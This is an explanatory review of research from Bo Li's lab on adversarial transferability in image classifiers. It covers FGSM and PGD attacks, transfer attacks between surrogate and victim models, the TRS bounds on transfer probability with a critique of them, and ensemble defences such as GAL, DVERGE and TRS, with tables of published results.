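# Bo Li's lab on adversarial transferability and robust ensembles

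## What are transferable adversarial examples, and what did Bo Li's lab ask about them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a change to a photograph's pixels that is too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. An adversarial example built to fool one model often fools others too, even models with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this adversarial transferability. It matters for security because attackers can develop an attack using their own model, then use it against another model without access to its internals.

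Bo Li's lab, then at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published two papers on adversarial transferability in 2021. One bounds the probability that an attack transfers and uses the result to build a defence. The other connects the transfer of attacks with the transfer of useful knowledge between tasks. The few ideas behind both papers can be illustrated with a four-pixel image.

### One step against a linear classifier

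Suppose the pixels have brightness x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2). A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. With weights (1, −2, 3, −2), the score is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.2. A positive score means "7" and a negative one means "3". The image is a 7, so the classifier is right, but only by a small margin.

An attacker wants to raise the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model is. The loss gradient gives the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest, and the rate of that rise. Here the loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient points opposite to the weights and its signs are (−, +, −, +). If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.05, the perturbation budget, the best attack changes every pixel by the full 0.05 in the direction of its sign. This gives x′ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.25). The new score is 0.45 − 0.90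 + 0.75 − 0.50 = −0.2, and the classifier now outputs "3".

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote it as x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The score moved by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. That sum grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays at ε, so large images are easier to attack than small ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. One FGSM step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used an ε of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is clearly visible, but people can still read the digits.

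For a linear classifier, one step is the strongest possible attack. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a stronger attack takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and starts from a random point near the original image. Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly, and a defence can look good under FGSM but fail under PGD. The main defence for a single model is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples made against it. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in an early MNIST test to cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

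### From the surrogate to the victim

Everything so far has assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker can read the model's weights and use its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate model and tries the resulting adversarial example on a separate victim model. The table shows how two other classifiers respond to the altered four-pixel image, which was built using only the first classifier. All three had classified the original image with equal confidence.

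| Classifier | Weights | Score, original | Score, altered | Cosine with the surrogate's loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (1, −2, 3, −2) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Victim A | (2, −2, 2, −3) | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.93 |
| Victim B | (1, 3, 1, −1), then subtract 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column is the gradient similarity, S: the cosine of the angle between two models' loss gradients, 1 when they line up and 0 when they are perpendicular. Victim A has nearly the surrogate's gradient and falls to the attack. Victim B's gradient is perpendicular and its score does not move at all. (Perpendicular gradients do not always give exactly zero movement under FGSM, because a step along the signs departs a little from the gradient itself. Victim B's weights make it come out even.)

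Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that this works against commercial systems. They sent inputs to a victim model, recorded the labels it returned, trained a surrogate on those labels, and built adversarial examples on the surrogate. With 800 queries and a logistic-regression surrogate, they made a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the adversarial examples and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. A pure transfer attack needs no queries if the attacker has suitable data for training a surrogate.

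Transfer rates vary widely with the pair of models. In the MNIST experiments of Papernot and colleagues, attacks transferred between logistic-regression models more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. In a separate test with five kinds of surrogate, including neural networks, a neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the adversarial examples, depending on the surrogate, and a decision tree between 47.20% and 89.29%. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) also found wide variation in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, using attacks built on ResNet-50, a common image network, that could change each pixel by up to 16/255. A multi-step version of FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but VGG-16, another convolutional network, only 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer 7.5%. Single-step FGSM fooled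 ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time but transferred better, fooling VGG-16 54.6% of the time and the transformer 11.9%. An attack can evidently fit its surrogate too closely. Newer methods correct for this, and one of them, GRA, reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the transformer.

### Explanations before 2021

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation. They argued that networks behave largely linearly and that training on the same task gives different networks similar weights, so a change to the input that fools one network also fools the others. To check this, they looked at adversarial examples that both a deep network and a simple linear-style classifier got wrong, and found that the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) questions the claim about weights. It cites a finding that the weights of different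 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, are not similar, and suggests that the similarity may exist only for small datasets.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many mutually perpendicular directions lead from an input to adversarial examples, which are not isolated from one another. If a step needs only a fraction α of the effect of a step of the same size along the gradient, up to 1/α² perpendicular directions can work, or 25 when α is one fifth. For two fully connected MNIST networks, they found about 44 working directions per image on the surrogate, and about 25 of these also worked on the victim. Random perturbations drawn from the space these directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89%.

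The figure of 25 transferable directions comes from one pair of small networks. For a pair of convolutional networks on the same digits, Tramèr and colleagues found about 15 directions on the surrogate and only 2.24 that transferred. Yet people often quote the 25 as a general property of adversarial examples. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), for instance, uses it to argue that testing a system against every possible transfer attack may be infeasible.

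Their measurements of decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's label changes, are probably more informative. In a given direction from an image, two models' boundaries were usually closer to each other than either was to the image, so an attack that goes slightly past the first boundary tends to cross the second as well. Adversarial training, in the form they tested, widened the gap between boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, far too little to stop a perturbation of length 5. But they also built a variant of MNIST on which attacks failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, even though neither model was robust. So transfer is very common but not inevitable, and a defence aimed only at transfer is at least possible.

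Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, gave a formula relating gradient similarity to transfer. It measures the attacker's budget as a straight-line length ε and treats the victim's loss as linear over that distance. A white-box attacker then raises the loss by ε times the length of the victim's gradient. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient raises it by that amount times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so at 60 degrees the transfer attack raises the loss half as much. Under this formula, an attack transfers better if the victim has a large gradient or the surrogate's gradient lines up with it. Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, that the surrogate's loss should change little when the model is retrained on fresh data, which makes simpler models better surrogates. Their experiments on digits, faces and Android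 malware supported all three.

The weak spot is the assumption of linearity. Two models can have perpendicular gradients at the original image and nearly parallel ones a short step away, in which case the cosine at the starting point predicts very little. What limits this is smoothness. A model is β-smooth if, between any two inputs, its loss gradient changes by at most β times the distance between them:

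‖∇loss(x₁) − ∇loss(x₂)‖ ≤ β · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

A smaller β means a smoother model, so a gradient measured at one point is a better guide to the model's behaviour nearby. Li's lab made smoothness a condition for low transfer between two models, which none of the work above did.

### Ensembles whose members fail differently

An ensemble combines the outputs of several base models, usually by averaging their predicted probabilities. Ordinary ensembles give little protection against adversarial examples. An attack has to mislead enough base models to swing the average, but an attack on one member can transfer to the others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ensemble of twelve networks on MNIST from different random starts. Its error rate was 91.1% under FGSM attacks on the whole ensemble and 87.9% under attacks on just one network. By 2020 three groups had tried to train base models that would not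 make the same mistakes.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which diversifies the base models' outputs. It encourages the models to agree on the right label but spread their remaining probability differently. Given an image of a cat, one model might rank "dog" second and another "truck". ADP takes each model's probabilities for the wrong labels, scales them to a vector of length 1, and rewards the ensemble for the volume these vectors span, which is largest when they are all perpendicular. It also rewards uncertainty in the averaged prediction. Pang and colleagues proved that the volume reward has no effect alone, because the models can put all their probability on the right label, leaving nothing to diversify.

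In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) introduced gradient alignment loss (GAL), which directly penalises cosine similarity between each pair of base models' loss gradients during training and weighs the most similar pairs most heavily. They tested ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using transfer attacks from a separately trained ensemble of the same design. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy under the most damaging attack rose from 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble to 50.0% with GAL, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. At a budget of 0.09, accuracy with GAL under the most damaging attack was only 11.7%.

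Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argued that the weaknesses models share are what matter, and that neither outputs nor gradients capture them. They built on the idea from Ilyas and colleagues that image datasets contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person and vanish under slight noise. Networks trained on the same data learn many of the same non-robust features. To expose them, DVERGE takes two images, such as a cat and a truck, and alters the truck within the budget until one of a base model's hidden layers responds to it as it does to the cat. The altered image still looks like a truck to a person, but that base model tends to classify it as a cat. The other base models then train on the altered image with the label "truck", and the process is repeated for each base model.

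This resembles adversarial training, except that no base model trains on attacks against itself. Each model can therefore keep some non-robust features, and the accuracy they bring, as long as the other models rely on different ones. Yang and colleagues reported that attacks almost stopped transferring between base models, but they had to add adversarial training to get robustness to white-box attacks as well.

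### The two papers from Illinois

GAL and DVERGE differ on whether dissimilar gradients are worth pursuing, and neither includes a proof about transfer. *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) addresses both points. Its first author is Zhuolin Yang, not the Yang of DVERGE, and the others are Linyi Li, Xiaojun Xu, Shiliang Zuo, Qian Chen, Pan Zhou, Benjamin Rubinstein, Ce Zhang and Bo Li. Five of the nine were at Illinois, and the rest were at Tencent, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, the University of Melbourne and ETH Zurich. The preprint dates from April 2021, and the paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

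The lab asked under what conditions an attack must transfer, how to bound the probability that it does, and whether they could lower that probability to make an ensemble more robust. They count an attack as transferred only if both models classify the original image correctly and misclassify the altered version, which excludes ordinary mistakes on clean images. If the attacker aims for a particular wrong label, both models must output that label. In *TRS*, transferability depends on both the similarity of the models' gradients and the models' smoothness. The defence of the same name, Transferability Reduced Smooth, trains the models to have less similar gradients and to be smoother.

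The other, slightly older paper, *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), appeared as a preprint in June 2020 and at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Kaizhao Liang and Jacky Y. Zhang were joint first authors, and their co-authors were Boxin Wang, Zhuolin Yang, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Bo Li. All six were at Illinois, where Li's group is called the Secure Learning Lab, according to the Siebel School's *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI*. The university's directory lists Li as an associate professor in the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science (Illinois Experts, *Bo Li*). In July 2026, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported on Meta's acquisition of the team at Virtue AI, which included Li (雷峰网, *独家解读丨为什么是 Virtue AI？*).

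Knowledge transferability is how well a model trained on one task performs on another after light fine-tuning, as when a network trained on general photographs is adapted to medical scans. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues warned in a footnote against confusing it with the transfer of attacks. Liang and colleagues asked whether the two are connected, and whether measuring one could indicate the other. Salman and colleagues had hinted at a connection in 2020, when they found that adversarially trained ImageNet models adapt better to new tasks than ordinary ones do.

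## When must an attack on one model also fool another?

Call the surrogate F and the victim G. The attacker takes an input x with true label y and adds a change δ of straight-line length at most ε, producing x′. For a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label y_t, the definition of transfer in *TRS* is, in symbols:

F(x) = y, G(x) = y, F(x′) = y_t, G(x′) = y_t

In an untargeted attack, the last two conditions become F(x′) ≠ y and G(x′) ≠ y. The lab's two main theorems give lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer for a randomly drawn input. Transfer only counts when both models classify the clean input correctly, so if each model mislabels a different 10% of clean images, the probability cannot exceed 80%.

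### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

The first figure in *TRS* shows two decision boundaries that can be arbitrarily close together yet perpendicular almost everywhere. Saw-toothed boundaries have this property. Suppose an input has two coordinates, u and v, and s(u) is a zigzag that rises and falls at 45 degrees and stays between −h and h. Model F scores the input v + s(u), model G scores it v − s(u), and each model changes its label where its score crosses zero.

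On one side of a tooth, F's gradient is (1, 1) and G's is (−1, 1), and on the other side they swap. The two gradients are perpendicular everywhere except at the corners, but both boundaries stay in a band within h of the line v = 0. An attacker who pushes an input from above this band to below it fools both models. Smaller teeth bring the boundaries closer together without changing the angle between the gradients.

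Smoothness limits how quickly a model's gradient can turn. To turn through 90 degrees, a gradient of length g must change by √2 · g, which takes a distance of at least √2 · g/β in a β-smooth model. If this distance exceeds the attacker's budget, the gradient cannot turn that far at any point the attacker can reach from x.

### The lower bound

Theorem 1 assumes that both models are β-smooth and that the attack fails on the surrogate for at most a fraction a of inputs. Then:

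Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − a) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + a) + c_F(1 − a)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − a) / (c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S_low)

Here η_F and η_G are the models' error rates on clean inputs, and S_low is the smallest cosine between their loss gradients at any input and for any label. The remaining constants are:

c_F = max over x of [min_y ℓ_F(x′, y) − ℓ_F(x, y_t) + βε²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_F(x, y_t)‖

c_G = min over x of [min_y ℓ_G(x′, y) − ℓ_G(x, y_t) − βε²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_G(x, y_t)‖

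ℓ_F(x, y) is F's loss on input x for label y, and each model outputs the label with the lowest loss. Both constants are normally negative, and they are easier to read with the sign flipped. Every successful attack on the surrogate must travel at least d_F = −c_F down the surrogate's gradient. Travelling d_G = −c_G down the victim's gradient is always enough to make the victim output y_t.

The proof has three steps.

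1. **Taylor expansion.** The loss for y_t at x′ equals the loss at x plus δ · ∇ℓ, give or take βε²/2. This turns "the model outputs y_t" into a distance along the gradient, which is where d_F and d_G come from.
2. **The angle lemma.** Two arrows of length 1 whose cosine is S have tips √(2 − 2S) apart. The distances that δ covers along the two gradients therefore differ by at most ε√(2 − 2S).
3. **Markov's inequality.** A quantity that is never negative reaches t with probability at most its mean divided by t. The lab applies this to ε minus the distance covered down the victim's gradient, which gives a limit on how often the attack falls short of d_G. Subtracting the surrogate's failures and both models' clean errors completes the bound.

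The lab reads the result as C − k√(1 − S_low), with C and k both positive constants, so that more similar gradients guarantee more transfer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, repeated this reading for their own version of the bound. Whether C is positive can be checked by arithmetic on the published formula, which rearranges to:

{(1 − a)[d_F − d_G − ε√(2 − 2S_low)] − 2aε} / (ε − d_G) − (η_F + η_G)

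Transfer between two identical models is near certain, because whatever fools one fools the other, yet the bound in this case is zero or less. This is because c_F is a maximum with the curvature term added and c_G is a minimum with it subtracted, so c_F is at least c_G, and d_F is no larger than d_G. C can be positive only if c_G is above c_F, meaning that the victim's hardest input needs a smaller perturbation than the surrogate's easiest one. The lab argues that c_G is small because β is small and gradients are large. The same argument would make c_F small too, and then C is about −2a − (η_F + η_G), which is not positive.

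The angle requirement is also strict. An attack's perturbation can't exceed its budget, so d_F is at most ε, and d_G is positive for any ordinary victim. The bound can then exceed zero only if √(2 − 2S_low) is below 1, which requires a cosine above 0.5 at every input. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.14 between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 victim on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, 71.4% of their untargeted attacks and 32.7% of their targeted ones still transferred.

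Even when the bound exceeds zero, it is much too low. Suppose ε = 1, d_F = 0.9, d_G = 0.3 and S_low = 0.9, with no clean errors and an attack that always fools the surrogate. Theorem 1 guarantees transfer on only 22% of inputs. But the first two steps of its proof show that every attack moves the input at least 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 down the victim's gradient, and 0.3 is enough to fool the victim, so all of these attacks transfer. In general, an attack that fools the surrogate must also fool the victim whenever d_F − ε√(2 − 2S_low) is at least d_G. This condition is simpler than the theorem's bound, and the proof's use of Markov's inequality only weakens the result.

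*TRS* includes another lower bound that replaces the budget on each input with a limit, ρ, on how far the attack shifts the distribution of inputs as a whole. If two binary classifiers each have an error rate of at most r, an attack that fails on the surrogate at rate a fails on the victim at a rate of at most a + 2r + ρ. But this bound guarantees no transfer if people would still give the altered inputs their original labels. In that case, the attack raises the probability of the set of inputs that the surrogate gets wrong from at most r to at least 1 − a, and ρ is at least as large as the change in any set's probability. So ρ is at least 1 − a − r, and the limit on the attack's failure rate on the victim is at least 100%.

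### The upper bound

Theorem 2 also assumes that no loss gradient is longer than B. The ceiling is:

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_high)/2)) − βε²]

The formula applies only when the denominator is positive. ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' mean losses on clean inputs, S_high is the largest cosine between their gradients anywhere, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model has for the target label on any input.

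The proof again starts from a Taylor expansion. To fool a model, the attack must raise the loss for the true label above the loss for y_t. The angle lemma this time is that one step cannot point closely along both models' gradients. The best compromise is halfway between them, so any step has at most √((1 + S_high)/2) of its full effect on at least one model, or 71% if the gradients are perpendicular. The attack can still fool that model only if the model's clean loss was already at least as large as the denominator. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the mean loss divided by the denominator. Adding the two models' probabilities gives the ceiling, which holds for every possible δ, including one built with full knowledge of both models.

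Suppose each model has a mean loss of 0.05, ℓ_min = 3 and βε² = 0.1. The table gives the ceiling on transfer for a weak attack and a stronger one. The last row comes from applying the same proof to the surrogate alone, which gives ξ_F / (ℓ_min − 2εB − βε²). This is also a valid ceiling on transfer, since an attack that fails on the surrogate cannot transfer.

| Case | εB = 0.5 | εB = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
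| Aligned gradients | 5.3% | 100% |
| Perpendicular gradients | 4.9% | 19.6% |
| Aligned gradients, B halved | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Surrogate alone, B not halved | 2.6% | 50% |

In both columns, gradient size matters more than angle. Halving B with aligned gradients lowers the ceiling exactly as much as pointing them in opposite directions. For the weak attack, the angle hardly matters, and the ceiling from the surrogate alone is lower than every two-model ceiling. An attack this weak would fail on the surrogate at least 97% of the time, so there is little to transfer. The second model helps only near the edge of the theorem's range, where perpendicular gradients cut the ceiling from 100% to 19.6%.

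The assumption about ℓ_min is harder to accept. With the usual cross-entropy loss, ℓ_min = 3 means that neither model gives the target label more than a 5% probability on any input. Taken literally, that includes real members of the target class, for which the loss should be close to zero, so the condition fails for any competent classifier. The untargeted version avoids this by counting only wrong labels. But ℓ_min is still the smallest loss over all inputs, so one input confidently given the wrong label can break the condition. With aligned gradients and εB = 0.5, the condition fails if either model gives a wrong label a probability of 33% on a single image.

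Both theorems are reasonable guides to whether a change will raise or lower the transfer rate, but neither is much use for predicting the rate itself. More similar gradients raise both the lower and upper bounds on transfer, and larger gradients raise the upper bound. The angle lemmas hold exactly at each input, regardless of the worst case at other inputs.

Making two models smoother (a smaller β) lowers the upper bound on transfer and raises the lower bound. This ties transfer more closely to gradient similarity, but does not by itself make transfer rarer. The lab gives this as its reason for controlling both smoothness and gradient similarity when it trains an ensemble.

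### Do smoother surrogates produce better attacks?

If smoothness raises the lower bound on transferability, an attacker should want a smooth surrogate. Zhang and colleagues tested this, starting from an observation known as "little robustness". Adversarially training a surrogate with a small budget makes its attacks transfer better than an ordinary surrogate's, but a large budget removes the benefit. They used separate smoothness values for the surrogate and the victim, measured by the loss's maximum curvature around real data points instead of over all possible inputs.

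Adversarial training had two opposing effects. It made surrogates smoother, mostly at small budgets. It also made their gradients less similar to the victim's, and the similarity kept falling as the budget grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on altered images shifts the surrogate away from the data the victim learned from. They found a similar loss of similarity with several kinds of data augmentation, which supports the idea but doesn't prove it.

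The next table gives some of their results for untargeted attacks on VGG-16 with a budget of 8/255. The surrogates were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Surrogate's training | Mean gradient cosine with victim, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.14 | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.05 | 44.8–46.8% | 9.1–13.2% |
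| Input gradient regularisation | 0.14 | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 0.20 | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 0.22 | 96.6% | 76.6% |

Input gradient regularisation, which penalises large loss gradients, is the best evidence that smoothing the surrogate helps attacks transfer. It leaves the cosine almost unchanged on CIFAR-10, makes the surrogate much smoother, and raises attack success by 22 percentage points. Label smoothing, which trains a model on slightly uncertain labels, is the counterexample. It also makes the surrogate smoother, but the cosine falls by two thirds and the attacks become much less successful.

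SAM looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. It smooths the surrogate less than input gradient regularisation does but aligns its gradients better with other models'. SAM generally produced better surrogates than input gradient regularisation on CIFAR-10 but worse ones on ImageNette. The best surrogates were trained with both SAM and a direct penalty on how fast the loss or the outputs change with the input. So a smoother surrogate usually helps, provided its gradients still resemble the victim's.

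Across all their surrogates, attack success correlated with gradient similarity at 0.59 to 0.92 and with smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77. Smoothness mattered more at larger budgets. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, increasing the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 raised the correlation for smoothness from 0.61 to 0.77 and lowered the one for similarity from 0.92 to 0.82. This matches the theorems, in which the curvature term grows with the square of the budget ε. These correlations are more useful than the bounds, although they come from small image datasets and only a few network designs.

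In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied attacks built on several surrogates at once. They treat the surrogates as a sample from a population of possible victims, much as training images are a sample from all images. Their "transferability error" is the difference in average loss across that population between the best adversarial example within the budget and the one the attacker found. The upper bound on this error is smaller when the surrogates are more numerous, less dependent on each other, and simpler. For fully connected networks, the part due to complexity is at most proportional to the size of the weights divided by the square root of the number of surrogates, so quadrupling the number of surrogates halves that limit.

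Yao and colleagues recommend simpler surrogates mainly when the attack overfits them, which fits the evidence that smoothness helps up to a point. Their attacks succeeded more often against a separate ResNet-18 as they added surrogates, up to 18. The evidence for diversity is weaker. They measured it as the variance of the surrogates' predictions, and on CIFAR-10 this variance was about 100 times smaller than the other part of the loss. In their survey of earlier theory, they also reverse the lab's similarity result, saying that less similar gradients improve transfer.

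### Smoothness in the victim

A defender chooses the victim model but not the surrogate, and for the victim the advice on smoothness seems to reverse. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, argue that a less smooth victim is harder to fool with a transferred attack but easier to fool with a query attack, in which the attacker sends inputs to the victim and uses its outputs to improve the next attempt. They varied smoothness indirectly, mainly through the learning rate, which scales each update to the model's weights. A lower rate produced less smooth models.

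For a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 0% to 48%. Accuracy fell from 26% to 13% under query attacks and from 95% to 83% on clean images. On ImageNet, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks only from 11% to 20% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 22 percentage points. The learning rate affects much more than a model's smoothness, so these experiments cannot isolate smoothness as the cause.

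Zimmer and Karame's theory does not settle it either. They split Theorem 2 into one fraction for each model. In their formula, more curvature in the victim shrinks the denominator of its fraction and raises the ceiling, although they state that the ceiling falls as the victim becomes less smooth. Any fall has to come from lower gradient similarity, and they found that the median cosine with a fixed surrogate dropped from about 0.25 to near 0 as they lowered the learning rate. With these medians as S_high and the weak attack from the worked example, an 80% rise in the victim's curvature would cancel the gain from lower similarity.

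Their finding can still be compatible with the lab's advice to smooth the models in an ensemble. The lab trains all the base models together, so it can both smooth them and keep their gradients dissimilar. But an outside attacker uses a surrogate model that the defender has never seen. If the surrogate's gradients resemble the ensemble's, the lower bound suggests that smoothing could help the attack.

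## Does training for dissimilar gradients and smoothness make an ensemble harder to fool?

The defence in *TRS* trains several base models together and adds a penalty for each pair of them, F and G, on each training image x:

λ_a · |cos(∇ℓ_F(x), ∇ℓ_G(x))| + λ_b · max over x̂ of [‖∇ℓ_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇ℓ_G(x̂)‖]

The maximum covers every image x̂ that differs from x by at most r in each pixel, and λ_a and λ_b weight the two terms. The first term falls as the two loss gradients approach a right angle, and the second falls as the gradients get shorter.

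GAL minimises the plain cosine, which is lowest at −1, when the gradients point in opposite directions. Any small change that lowers one model's loss then raises the other's. The lab worried that such models would contradict each other rather than just differ, so it used the absolute value, which is lowest at 0. This is a practical choice that doesn't follow from the theory, because the upper bound on transfer keeps falling until the cosine reaches −1. In an ensemble of three, though, the pairs couldn't all reach −1, because three gradients can't all be more than 120 degrees apart, a cosine of −0.5.

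The second term is a proxy for the smoothness limit β, which is hard to control directly. The lab argues that penalising large gradients keeps a network's weights small, which limits how fast the gradient can change. If the penalty applied only at the training image, the gradient could still be large nearby, so the lab looks for the steepest point around the image and applies the penalty there.

Gradient length and smoothness are different properties, though. A loss that rises in a straight line has a β of 0 however steep it is. Gradient length is a separate quantity, B, in the transfer bounds, and keeping it small protects even a single model. A model misclassifies an image only if it gives the true label a probability of 50% or less, which means a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69. If its loss on the clean image is 0.05, an attack must raise the loss by at least 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image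 has 3,072 colour values, so an attack with ε = 0.02 moves it a straight-line distance of at most 0.02 × √3072 = 1.11. If the model's gradient stays shorter than 0.64/1.11 = 0.58 throughout that region, no attack within the budget can fool it, whichever model the attacker used. So some of the robustness of TRS comes from stronger base models rather than from reduced transfer between them.

### One training step

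For an ensemble of three, a training step goes as follows.

1. Set the radius r. It starts small and grows steadily from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next.
2. Take a batch of images and compute the absolute cosine for each of the three pairs of models.
3. For each pair, search for the steepest nearby point. The search takes six PGD steps of size r/3, but moves the image to lengthen the gradients instead of to raise the loss.
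4. Average the penalties over the pairs and add the base models' average cross-entropy loss, which keeps them accurate.
5. Adjust the weights of all three models to reduce the total.

Steps 3 and 5 require derivatives of the gradients, which makes training slow. On one RTX 2080 graphics card, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 1,292 seconds, compared with 350 seconds for DVERGE. Over the 200 epochs the lab used, training would take about 72 hours, compared with 19 for DVERGE.

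### Results against other ensembles

The lab used three ResNet-20 base models and compared TRS with six other ensembles: ADP, GAL, DVERGE, two versions of boosting (which trains models one after another to correct earlier mistakes), and CKAE, which diversifies gradients using another measure of similarity. The white-box PGD attacks took 50 steps from each of five random starts. For the transfer attacks, the lab used three ordinary ensembles as surrogates and made 18 attempts on each image, counting the defence as failed if any attempt succeeded.

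| Test | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box PGD, ε = 0.15 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.8% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, clean images | 91.6% | 88.3% | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, white-box FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 58.8% | 19.2% | 63.8% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, white-box PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer attack, ε = 0.04 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 28.2% | 55.0% |

The MNIST result is the most impressive but the easiest to question. DVERGE's developers had not tested it on MNIST, so the Illinois lab had to choose DVERGE's settings. The TRS figure is the best from eight settings the lab tried, and the other seven gave between 57.4% and 82.9%. Even the worst of these is twice DVERGE's score.

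On CIFAR-10 the white-box gains are much smaller. TRS beats DVERGE 50.5% to 37.1% under PGD at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.02 PGD fools both ensembles on most images. DVERGE beats TRS under single-step FGSM. The lab plotted the decision boundaries and suggested that DVERGE mainly protects against changes along the gradient direction, the only one FGSM uses, while TRS is smoother in many directions. An attacker with white-box access would choose PGD, so the FGSM result is only a minor weakness of TRS.

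TRS does better against transfer attacks than white-box attacks. At ε = 0.02, it classified 76.1% of images correctly under the transfer attack, compared with 15.1% under white-box PGD. The lab also tried three attacks designed to transfer better, at ε = 0.05. TRS kept 45.1–50.0% accuracy and DVERGE kept 32.4–38.3%. The gap was wider in the 18-attempt test at the same ε, where TRS kept 45.5% and DVERGE 14.4%. All the surrogates in the 18-attempt test were ensembles with ordinary training. A smooth surrogate would be a harder test, given the evidence that smoother surrogates usually produce better attacks.

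### How much does each term contribute?

The lab retrained the ensemble with parts of the penalty removed. The last column uses the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which balances the size of the change against the chance of fooling the model rather than using a fixed budget.

| Penalty | MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.02 | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
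| Similarity, plus gradient length at the training image | 30.2% | 0.5% | 30.7% |
| Smoothness term only | 80.7% | 13.8% | 43.0% |
| Both terms (TRS) | 85.1% | 15.1% | 58.1% |

Dissimilar gradients alone give no protection against PGD. This is consistent with the theory, under which perpendicular gradients don't guarantee protection if the models aren't smooth. Training also needs to search around each image for points where the gradient is large, because penalising the gradient only at the training image gives almost no protection on CIFAR-10.

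In *TRS*, the lab wrote that the smoothness term contributes "slightly more" than the similarity term. This understates the smoothness term's contribution. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the smoothness term alone gives more than 90% of the full result. Adding the similarity term improves the result by only 1.3 percentage points there, but by 15 under CW.

Attacks do transfer less between the base models. At ε = 0.04 on CIFAR-10, the lab could fool the base models individually, but of the defences it compared, only DVERGE and TRS had low transfer between their base models. The ablation doesn't include a single network trained with the smoothness term, which would show how much of the 13.8% requires an ensemble.

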